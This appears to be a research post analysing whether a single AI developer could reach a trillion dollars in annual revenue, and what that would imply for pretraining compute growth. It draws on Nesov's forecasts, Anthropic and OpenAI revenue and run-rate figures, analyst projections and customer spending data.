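The Tribune puts the commitments that fall before December 2030 at about $447.5 billion, so the bill rises after the first year to around $116 billion a year. For that to be 55% of revenue, annual revenue would need to be about $210 billion. Tom's Hardware gets a similar bill of $103 billion a year by spreading the five largest deals evenly over their terms, except for one that it counts at its full monthly rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments.

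Not all of these promises are firm. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft have minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the chips. If revenue disappoints, compute will take a larger share of it for some years, but only because Anthropic must still make those payments. That wouldn't help it pay for a training system ten times larger.

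Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, so it could in principle move chips from serving customers to training for the few months of a pretraining run. If a developer could put its whole compute budget of 55% of revenue behind the training system, the two-year step from $140 billion would need about $390 billion of revenue, with the other costs included. But Anthropic has been short of compute for its customers, and it would lose sales with every chip it moved to training. More realistically, the largest training system will get less than the 36%, because that figure also covers experiments, later training stages and staff using Claude.

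In Nesov's newer forecasts for 2028 and 2030, pretraining uses 25–30% of a developer's compute. If the developer spends 55% of its revenue on compute, as Anthropic does, pretraining would take 14–17% of revenue. This suggests the share is probably somewhat below 20%, but the estimate is rough at best because it combines one person's guess about capacity with half a year of one company's accounts.

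### Starting from 2 gigawatts

The comment describes models trained on 2-gigawatt systems, which cost about $90 billion each at Nesov's later prices of $40–50 billion per gigawatt. The $140 billion in the first table was originally the price of about 5 gigawatts, but at the later prices it would buy about 3.

Starting from $90 billion, a tenfold step in training compute would cost about $459 billion if it took two years, $234 billion if it took four, and $90 billion if it took just under seven. If 20% of revenue goes to the compute, which is used for five years with no other costs, the annual revenue needed is again equal to the price. For the two-year step, it rises to about $920 billion with a 10% share and falls to about $260 billion with a 35% share. The extra 10% a year for power, upkeep and financing would raise each of these revenue figures by half.

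Nesov's rules of thumb give lower answers. In one LessWrong discussion he estimated that $100 billion of revenue a year would support a 5-gigawatt training system, and in another that $250–500 billion would support 10 to 20 gigawatts. If the price of a gigawatt stays about the same, the two-year step from 2 gigawatts leads to a system of about 10 gigawatts, which by his rules would need $250 billion a year, and the four-year step leads to one of about 5 gigawatts, which would need $100 billion. These figures are close to the results for a 35% share without other costs ($260 billion and $130 billion), and about half the results for a 20% share.

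The rules give lower revenue requirements because they assume training takes a larger share of revenue. They assume $20–25 billion of revenue per gigawatt of the training system. Each gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year by Nesov's estimate, so training takes 40–50% of revenue. For the 5-gigawatt case, he pictured a company that spends $50 billion a year on training compute and another $50 billion on serving customers, which leaves nothing from its $100 billion of revenue for salaries. This isn't unreasonable for a company that keeps raising money from investors, since Anthropic's compute bill in early 2025 was twice its revenue, but the training share is too high for a company that has to cover its costs from sales.

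Nesov thought at the time that one company could earn at most about $100 billion a year without much more capable models. Anthropic's run rate is already most of that amount.

By the same rules, a trillion dollars a year would support a 40-gigawatt training system. With 20 times the power of the 2-gigawatt system and two years of chip progress, it would be about 39 times as fast. If Nesov still held to these rules, he would estimate that a single 14-fold step needs less than a trillion dollars a year.

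The comment's numbers fit much better if a lower share of revenue goes to the training system. At 15%, and with a gigawatt costing $10 billion a year, each gigawatt needs about $67 billion of revenue. A trillion dollars would then support 15 gigawatts, or 7.5 times the power of the 2-gigawatt system. Two years of chip progress would nearly double the larger system's speed, making it about 14.7 times as fast as the 2-gigawatt one. That is almost exactly the increase Nesov expects a trillion dollars to buy. The match could be luck, because several inputs are uncertain by a quarter or more, but it shows that his threshold is reasonable for growth at the old pace.

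### How fast would a trillion dollars let pretraining grow?

Every row of the next table uses the more cautious assumptions: a 20% share, five years of use, and an extra 10% of the system's price each year for power, upkeep and financing. The last row starts from the 10-gigawatt pretraining system that Nesov now expects by the end of 2030.

| Starting system | Price ($ billion) | Revenue for a tenfold step in two years ($ billion) | In four years | In about seven years |
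|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts | 90 | 690 | 350 | 135 |
| About 3 gigawatts | 140 | 1,070 | 550 | 210 |
| 10 gigawatts | 450 | 3,440 | 1,760 | 675 |

Starting from either of the smaller systems, a tenfold increase in training compute over two years would need revenue of about a trillion dollars a year. Compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year, a little slower than the 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. With a 15% share, the two-year step would need $920 billion to $1.43 trillion, so the threshold could easily be somewhat higher than a trillion.

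Slower growth would take less than a trillion dollars of revenue. A tenfold step in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year, needs $350–550 billion with a 20% share and $470–730 billion with 15%. Nesov's newer estimates have pretraining growing about 1.7-fold a year between 2029 and 2031, so a company with half a trillion dollars of revenue could roughly sustain the pace that he already counts as a slowdown. That is still clearly faster than the 1.4-fold a year that better chips provide on their own. The condition "unless an AI company earns a trillion dollars" is therefore fair for keeping up the old pace, but too strict for avoiding the slow growth of a flat budget.

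This is a problem for the comment, which allows that the extra step might not arrive until the mid-2030s. If the step takes six years, better chips account for a factor of about 7.5 in the 14-fold increase, so the developer needs less than twice as much power as before. If it starts from 2 gigawatts with a 15% share, it then needs about $250 billion in revenue. It would need a trillion dollars only if Nesov means that the step comes on top of the ordinary improvement in chips over those years.

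If the 10-gigawatt system arrives by 2030, the revenue threshold rises. A trillion dollars of revenue would then let a developer take the next tenfold step in about 5.7 years, only about a year sooner than with a flat budget, because much of the money would go to replacing what the company had already built. Replacing a 10-gigawatt system with another at the same price takes about $675 billion of revenue on the table's assumptions, or around $500 billion at Nesov's yearly cost per gigawatt.

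Nesov expects the leading developer to have 40 gigawatts of capacity by then, which would cost $360–440 billion a year at $9–11 billion per gigawatt per year. A company that spends 55% of its revenue on compute would need $650–800 billion in annual sales to pay for it. His newer forecast therefore already assumes either annual revenue not far short of a trillion dollars or a great deal of outside funding.

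If a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on the training system, the revenue growth it needs for a tenfold step in training compute does not depend on its starting revenue. A tenfold step in two years requires revenue to grow 5.1-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. Over four years, it requires 2.6-fold growth, or about 27% a year.

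## How fast is revenue growing, and when could it reach a trillion dollars?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues have both been growing faster than 2.3-fold a year, the rate a developer would need to sustain to increase its training compute tenfold every two years. How long either company would take to reach a trillion dollars a year depends partly on its starting revenue, which the two companies count differently.

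### Booked revenue

OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Anthropic was much smaller. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, citing the company's amended prospectus, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,089% in 2025 to $4.59 billion, so its 2024 revenue was about $0.39 billion.

| Booked revenue ($ billion) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
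|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | 13.07 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 6.7 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | not published |

Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had booked $33.24 billion for the year, about seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

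Anthropic's growth then slowed. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* gives quarterly growth of 132%, 144% and 47% for the first three quarters of 2026. A larger base doesn't fully explain the drop, because the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, based on the quarterly revenue in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

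The newsletter thezvi blames several models that users disliked, the way Anthropic's Fable model retains customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Some people also suspect a summer lull. The newsletter predicts a better fourth quarter because of the newer Opus 5.5. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has told investors its growth will probably slow, possibly sharply.

### Run rates

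Figures for October are available only as a run rate. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by taking 13 times its sales over the last 28 days to customers who pay by usage, then adding 12 times its monthly subscription income.

| Run rate ($ billion) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 | 6 |
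| July–August 2025 | 5 | 12–13 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | over 20 |
| April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| July–August 2026 | 65 | 40 |
| September 2026 | 71 | 50 or 68 |
| October 2026 | 81 | not published |

Many of Anthropic's figures come from its own announcements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* lists those for 2025, and another post by Willison (2026) collects the later ones, up to $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's figures come from both company statements and leaks. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reports the finance chief's figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Mukherjee (2025), in *OpenAI revenue doubles to $12 bn*, attributes the $12 billion figure for July 2025 to an unnamed source. AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* puts OpenAI at $24 billion in April 2026, when Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI.

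Anthropic's run rates agree well with its accounts. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, which is between its July and September run rates.

The run-rate figures also give a better idea of when growth slowed. Quarterly revenue is a total for three months, so the 47% increase mostly reflects growth between the middle of May and the middle of August. Between the end of July and September, the run rate rose by only 9%, but it rose by 14% in October. One month is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the recovery that thezvi expected. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, which would require growth of about 11% in both November and December.

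### OpenAI's two figures for September

In late September, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July (CNA, *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). Less than two weeks later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was almost $50 billion.

The main difference is how the companies count sales through cloud partners. Anthropic reports them gross, while OpenAI leaves them out of its run rate. Fortune (2026) warned in August that the two run rates might not be comparable.

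Investors tried to make OpenAI's revenue comparable to Anthropic's by adding those sales back. The Financial Times traced the $40 billion figure for August to this calculation, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. When OpenAI later said that revenue had grown by 70%, investors applied that increase to the $40 billion and got $68 billion, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains.

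The $68 billion is probably too high even as a gross figure. The 70% increase started at the beginning of July, but the $40 billion was for August, so investors counted some of the growth twice. OpenAI's monthly revenue rose by about 20% in July after it released a new model, according to a Financial Times report cited in 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026). If the $40 billion already included the July rise, the gross run rate in September was about $57 billion.

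The $50 billion figure fits OpenAI's booked revenue much better. If the run rate rose 70% to $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. That is close to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year.

Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would also be lower without its partners' cut, though how much lower is uncertain. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A Reuters analysis found that the cloud companies keep about 16% of each dollar they bring in, which would reduce the run rate to about $75 billion. But the prospectus shows that fees to partners of all kinds rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to 17% of the half-year's revenue. Deducting that share leaves about $68 billion. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI either way, but by less than in the headline figures.

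The two companies' combined total is $149 billion ($81 billion plus $68 billion), or about $118 billion using the lowest figure for each.

### How fast would they have to grow?

The next table gives the steady monthly growth that would bring each starting run rate to a trillion dollars. For example, a run rate of $149 billion at the end of October 2026 would have to grow 6.7-fold in 14 months to reach a trillion by the end of 2027, which requires growth of 14.6% a month. The row for OpenAI starts from the end of September.

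| Starting run rate | By end of 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, $149 billion | 14.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Both companies, lowest count, $118 billion | 16.5% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Anthropic alone, $81 billion | 19.7% | 10.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI alone, $50 billion | 22.1% | 11.7% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Starting from the lowest count instead of $149 billion raises the required growth by only about two percentage points for 2027 and half a point for 2030. It matters more whether the trillion has to come from one company or two, and Nesov's condition is about one company.

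*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI's newsletter, has the best long series on observed growth. It combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates, which removes the effect of Anthropic taking the lead from OpenAI. The combined run rate tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

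| Observed growth | Over the period | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies, 2024 | 3-fold | 9.6% |
| Both companies, 2025 | over 4-fold | over 12% |
| Both companies, January–August 2026 | 3.5-fold | about 17% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 9-fold | 20% |
| Anthropic, end of July to October 2026 | 1.25-fold | 7.6% |
| OpenAI, January–September 2026 | 2.5-fold | about 11% |

The growth figure for early 2026 is a little too high because the starting and ending totals apparently count OpenAI's revenue differently. The $105 billion total for August includes $40 billion for OpenAI, which investors had adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method, while the $30 billion starting total apparently uses OpenAI's own method. Using OpenAI's method for August too gives a total of roughly $95–100 billion, which means revenue grew a bit more than threefold over the eight months, still faster than in 2025.

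To earn a combined trillion dollars a year by the end of 2027, the two companies would have to grow faster than they did in either 2024 or 2025, and from a much larger base. Reaching it by the end of 2028 would take growth of 7.6% a month, or 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than in any full year so far. Reaching it by 2030 would take 1.6-fold a year.

Reaching a trillion dollars a year would be harder for Anthropic alone. Its revenue would need to grow 3.2-fold a year to get there by the end of 2028, 2.2-fold by the end of 2029, or 1.8-fold by the end of 2030. Its pace since July, 2.4-fold a year, was disappointing by its own standards, but Anthropic would still have to sustain it for nearly three years to reach a trillion around the end of August 2029.

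The annual run rate would also reach a trillion dollars before sales over a full year did. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 6.8% a month and its run rate reached a trillion in December 2029, its revenue for that year would be only about $710 billion. Its sales over twelve months would not reach a trillion until about the middle of 2030.

### Goldman Sachs and other analysts

Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from business customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic’s IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). The bank had a strong interest in a high number because it was helping to lead Anthropic's share sale. It described its model to a potential investor just as the company began marketing the shares, according to elbalad.news' Arabic summary of a Financial Times report (*جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك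 إلى 600 مليار دولار*).

The summary gives revenue of $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. The first two figures look low. Anthropic booked $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a total of $52 billion would leave $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter. Anthropic would take in about $20 billion that quarter even if sales stayed at their October level. If it kept growing at 7.6% a month, its 2027 revenue would be about $156 billion. Realtid's *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos* notes that Goldman's method differs from the one behind Anthropic's run rate, so these comparisons are approximate.

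The forecast is much bolder after 2027, with revenue more than tripling in two years and then growing another 55% in 2030. To reach a trillion dollars in 2031, revenue would have to grow 46% that year. If growth slowed to 40%, Anthropic would fall just short and reach it in 2032.

Goldman's model leaves little spare cash through 2030. In 2027, the operating loss peaks at $40.4 billion and free cash flow is minus $65.7 billion. Free cash flow first turns positive in 2030, at $33.6 billion, or about 5% of revenue. By then, spending on computing approaches $400 billion a year, or 58% of revenue, close to the 55% that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. Nesov's forecast of 40 gigawatts for the leading company at the end of 2030 would cost about the same amount each year. His newer compute forecasts are therefore consistent with Goldman's revenue forecasts, though both could be too high.

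Before it led SpaceX's share sale in June, Goldman also projected that revenue at SpaceX's AI division would rise about a hundredfold, from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030. Adding the $685 billion for Anthropic, another Goldman client, brings the total to just over a trillion dollars. Some of that revenue would be counted twice, because Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX.

New Street Research, a brokerage that rates Anthropic's shares a "buy", expects less. CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* reports its forecast of $53 billion of revenue in 2026 and $505 billion in 2030, when Anthropic would have 30 gigawatts of capacity and spend nearly $314 billion a year on compute. That compute spending is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, within Nesov's range of $9–11 billion.

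With $505 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic could roughly afford to increase training compute tenfold every four years, starting from the 2- or 3-gigawatt systems considered earlier. It couldn't do so starting from a 10-gigawatt system, because just replacing that system would require $500–675 billion in annual revenue.

Share prices also roughly indicate what investors expect. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion, assuming a gross margin of 40–50%. Anthropic then sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, and the shares opened at a value above $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Scaling PitchBook's estimate in proportion,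 a $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $540–700 billion of revenue in 2030. But the prospectus showed a much higher margin, about 85%, so investors may be expecting less revenue than that and more profit on each dollar of it.

### What the companies expect

In July 2026, OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion for the year and $350 billion in 2030, according to internal material that the Financial Times saw. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had discussed raising money at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, so it too had a reason to be optimistic. If revenue kept growing after 2030 at the forecast's rate of about 1.8-fold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2032. Over the five years to 2030, OpenAI expected to take in $840 billion and still run short of cash by about $278 billion.

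The $36 billion for 2026 looks achievable. OpenAI's revenue was $12.4 billion in the first half. If its annual run rate climbed steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion during the third quarter, it took in about $10 billion that quarter. Even if sales then stayed flat, the fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion.

Anthropic, a Goldman client, reportedly had an internal revenue forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028. Goldman's figures for 2027 and 2029 imply about $245 billion for 2028 if growth is steady between them, which is about a quarter higher.

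Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the company would need a trillion dollars in annual revenue within a few years to stay ahead of its own spending, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*. He wasn't predicting that Anthropic would get there. Early in 2026 he also warned that if you buy computing capacity for tenfold annual growth and sales grow only fivefold, "you go bankrupt". Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, but Goldman expects revenue to grow only 2.6-fold in 2027.

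### A trillion in 2027?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, has the most aggressive forecast. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he argued that Anthropic's run rate alone could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. He expects $420 billion even under heavy restrictions on AI development.

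Anthropic is one of his fund's largest investments, and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff. He also had investors to win back. The fund lost 67% of its value between its June high and the end of July, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*.

Anthropic would have to grow by 21% a month to go from $81 billion to $1.2 trillion in 14 months. It grew about that fast in 2025, but added only $8 billion over the whole year. At 21% a month, it would have to add well over $100 billion to its run rate in each of the last two months of 2027. The $420 billion case also requires growth to speed up, from the recent 7.6% a month to 12.5%.

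Mint reports a second forecast from the letter, that Anthropic and OpenAI together could have more than a trillion dollars of revenue in 2027. This makes more sense as a run rate than as booked revenue. If Anthropic's run rate grew steadily to $1.2 trillion by December, it would book only about $510 billion over the year, and OpenAI would have to book nearly as much for the total to reach a trillion.

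The AI critic Gary Marcus sees no "chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its projections. In reply, thezvi offered to bet, given good enough odds. New Constructs, an investment research firm, valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offer price. But its valuation doesn't give a date for reaching a trillion dollars in revenue, and a low valuation could reflect an expectation of thin profits even with fast sales growth.

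### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their revenue forecasts as results came in. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports Anthropic's forecasts from 2025 and OpenAI's forecast of $200 billion for 2030.

| Company forecast ($ billion) | For 2026 | For 2028 | For 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 15.2 | 70 | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 | – | 190–200 | – |
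| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 100 | 200 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 30 | – | over 280 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 36 | – | 350 |

Anthropic forecast $4.7 billion in revenue for 2025 and booked $4.59 billion. OpenAI forecast $13 billion and booked $13.07 billion. Anthropic's forecast for 2026, however, was far too low. The company sold more in the third quarter alone than it had expected to sell all year, and its October run rate exceeded its old target for 2028.

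So far, outsiders would have forecast badly by assuming that these companies exaggerate. But the forecasts have been tested only one or two years ahead, during a period when coding tools brought in much new business. The figures for 2030 depend on several more years of growth from a base many times larger, and errors in the yearly growth rate compound. If Anthropic reached the $136 billion that Goldman expects for 2027 and then grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, its revenue in 2030 would be about $460 billion, not $685 billion.

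### The fastest-growing companies in history

In 2025, Epoch AI looked for precedents for OpenAI's plan to reach $100 billion of revenue in 2028. The search relied largely on answers from AI models, with some manual checks, so it may have missed a few companies.

It found four American companies in the past fifty years whose annual revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google later reached $100 billion. Seven American companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the median company of the seven grew about 1.3-fold a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years.

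Very few large companies have even doubled their sales in a single year. Among those that already had more than $10 billion in sales, Epoch AI found only three that did: Gilead Sciences, Cheniere and Nvidia, which did it twice. Gilead had a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere benefited from a jump in gas prices. Sales at both levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

Epoch AI concluded from this record that OpenAI would probably miss its target. A year later, the record looks like a weak guide. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, which is most of the growth that took Tesla and Meta seven years. If Anthropic books the $136 billion that Goldman expects in 2027, its annual revenue will have grown from under $5 billion to over $100 billion in two years.

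Nvidia has also kept growing at a size where companies normally slow down. It had about $28 billion of annual revenue before its two years of doubling, and analysts expect about $700 billion in 2027, according to Visible Alpha, which collects their forecasts. Nvidia is a special case, because its customers have been spending money from investors and older businesses as well as what they earn from AI. But its growth weakens the argument that a company can't add hundreds of billions of dollars in sales within a few years.

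The next step, from $100 billion to a trillion, has no precedent at any speed.

### When will growth slow?

Growth must slow eventually. At threefold a year, Anthropic and OpenAI together would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out. They think a typical path would have growth falling from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of mature technology companies. The date of the trillion depends heavily on how soon that decline starts:

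| Growth from October 2026 | Both, from $149 billion | Anthropic alone, from $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, then 50%, then 25% a year | 2032 | 2035 |
| Triples, then doubles, then 50%, then 25% a year | 2029 | 2031 |

One extra year of tripling brings the trillion-dollar date forward by three or four years. On the slower path, Anthropic would have about $380 billion of revenue in October 2030, well below the forecasts from Goldman and New Street. It would reach a trillion dollars in the mid-2030s, when Nesov thinks the extra step in pretraining might come.

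OpenAI's run rate grew more than tenfold in the year after it launched ChatGPT, then only threefold in 2024. This precedent worries You and Bye because coding agents may have caused a similar burst of growth after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the slower third quarter would be an early sign that the burst is ending.

But OpenAI's revenue growth sped up in the same quarter. If it did take in about $10 billion, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 48% from the second quarter, or 14% a month. The quarterly rate was down from 75% the quarter before but still slightly higher than in 2025. Some of Anthropic's slowdown therefore probably reflects customers choosing OpenAI rather than spending less on AI overall.

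You and Bye think it matters whether sales grow because the models improve or because more people adopt existing ones. Adoption usually slows after a few years, while each improvement could start a new wave of adoption. They suggest that if models and sales both keep improving quickly and the combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving then. Reaching $300 billion by that date from $149 billion in October would take growth of about 7% a month.

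## Who would pay a trillion dollars a year for AI?

A trillion dollars a year is $10,000 for each of 100 million workers. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Split among those users, most of whom pay nothing, a trillion dollars is about $830 a year each, or $69 a month.

Some employers already spend $10,000 a year per worker on AI. Ramp, a corporate card company, sees the payments of more than 70,000 American businesses (Freedom Bunker, *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026). UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September* gives the AI spending of Ramp's median firm and its top 10%, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gives it for the top 1%. The table also lists two of Anthropic's subscription prices.

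| Rate of spending | $ per person per month | People needed for $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | 12–15 | 5.6–6.9 billion |
| Claude Pro subscription | 20 | 4.2 billion |
| Claude Max subscription, higher tier | 200 | 417 million |
| Top 10% of firms | 600–1,000 | 83–139 million |
| Top 1% of firms | 9,568 | 8.7 million |

AI companies would earn a trillion dollars a year if employers of about 100 million workers spent as much per worker as today's top 10% of firms. At the median firm's rate, it would take more workers than there are in the world. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, doubts that every industry will reach the top rate. Technology and finance companies want agents that write software, but a medical office or a car dealership may not.

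The top 1% are a poor guide to what an ordinary firm might pay. They spend about $115,000 a year per employee, as much as a good salary. Freedom Bunker describes the biggest spenders per employee as overwhelmingly venture-backed, so investors probably cover part of their bills. Some AI companies also buy tokens to resell inside their own products, so their AI spending per employee can be very high even if AI does none of their employees' work.

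### Where the money could come from

The research firm Gartner forecasts that the world will spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026, and a trillion dollars would be about 70% of that. WPP Media estimates that advertising spending was about $1.1 trillion in 2025, and nearly 90% of it would have to move to AI. Neither budget could plausibly supply the whole sum, but both could contribute. According to Sacra, OpenAI has begun testing adverts in ChatGPT, while Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of them.

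Wages are a much larger pool of money. Based on 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American managers, office staff, engineers, lawyers and specialists in business, finance and computing earned a little over $4 trillion in total. A trillion dollars is just under a quarter of that. There are about 48 million of these workers, with average pay of nearly $90,000, so spending $10,000 a year on AI for each would add about 11% to the wage bill. Employers would do this only if AI made the workers at least that much more productive, or let the firm manage with fewer of them. Even if every employer did it, the total would be $480 billion, and the rest of the trillion would have to come from consumers, other kinds of work or other countries.

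In these comparisons, as in Nesov's condition, one company earns the whole trillion, but customers also buy from its rivals. The research newsletter Exponential View estimates that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, as You and Bye report. Anthropic's run rate at the time was $65 billion, about a third of that. If Anthropic kept a third of the market, it would earn a trillion dollars a year only when customers were spending about $3 trillion a year on AI, or $30,000 for each of 100 million workers.

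The consultancy Bain started from the cost of computing instead. It estimated that the world could need 200 gigawatts of additional AI computing by 2030, and that paying for it would take $2 trillion of annual revenue, according to OODA Loop's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend*. Bain found that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if American companies moved their entire on-premises IT budgets to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. That leaves about $1.2 trillion a year for the whole industry.

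Bain's $2 trillion is the revenue needed, not a forecast of sales, and it may be too low. It equals $10 billion per gigawatt, which is about what Nesov thinks a gigawatt costs each year, so almost nothing would remain for salaries or profit. If compute took 55% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic, 200 gigawatts would require about $3.6 trillion in revenue. On the other hand, Bain may have overestimated the shortfall, because it seems to have counted only existing budgets and savings, and not spending on things that AI newly makes possible.

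Anthropic planned to tell investors that its potential revenue opportunity exceeds $30 trillion, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic Bets Big on AI With $30 Trillion Revenue Opportunity*. This is a total addressable market, meaning all the revenue in every market the company might one day serve, rather than a forecast. A trillion dollars is about 3% of that figure, but $30 trillion is roughly 30% of the world economy, so it presumably includes a lot of work that people now do for pay. SpaceX used a similar figure, $28.5 trillion, when it sold shares. Neither figure is good evidence of what customers will spend.

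In 2025, Nesov put the limit for one company far lower, at about $100 billion a year. He thought a company could reach it by making money from free users or by selling assistants to highly paid professionals. For free users, he quoted an OpenAI investor's calculation that 2 billion of them would bring in $120 billion a year at $5 each a month, half of what the investor thought Google or Facebook earned per user. To reach a trillion dollars a year, each of those users would have to bring in about $42 a month.

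Anthropic is approaching $100 billion mainly through sales to businesses. Passing that figure wouldn't prove Nesov wrong, because models have improved a lot in the meantime. He also left open whether one company could reach $250–500 billion as customers adopted the models of the time.

### Who pays Anthropic now?

Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. That averages about $2.2 million each. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Around 40 million smaller customers paid the remaining 26%, or about $230 each.

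If Anthropic earned a trillion dollars a year and large customers still supplied 74% of it, the company would need about 340,000 of them spending today's average. With its current 11,900 large customers, each would have to spend an average of $62 million a year.

Most of Anthropic's recent revenue growth came from existing customers. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 one year earlier would now spend roughly $900, even after subtracting those who cut back or left. Anthropic's total revenue rose about 13-fold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all its customers, roughly 70% of current revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier and 30% from new ones.

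That rate can't last long. If the customers of the past year raised their spending ninefold again, they alone would pay Anthropic more than $300 billion, over twice what Goldman Sachs expects for 2027. But many seem to be finding more uses for Claude. According to Financial Express, more than half of the large customers now use both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

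Anthropic depends less on its very largest customers than it used to. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, while the top five supplied about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter, customers outside the top five supplied 79%. Spending is still very uneven, though. The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker. Among businesses that use Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

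Few of these customers have promised to stay. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue but had promised its suppliers about $900 billion. Businesses have told Ramp that customers have more bargaining power in negotiations. They rarely commit to spending more than usual, and they get a discount when they do.

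Anthropic can also lose customers by competing with them. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Anthropic's own rules may reduce its revenue too, because customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied an estimated 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

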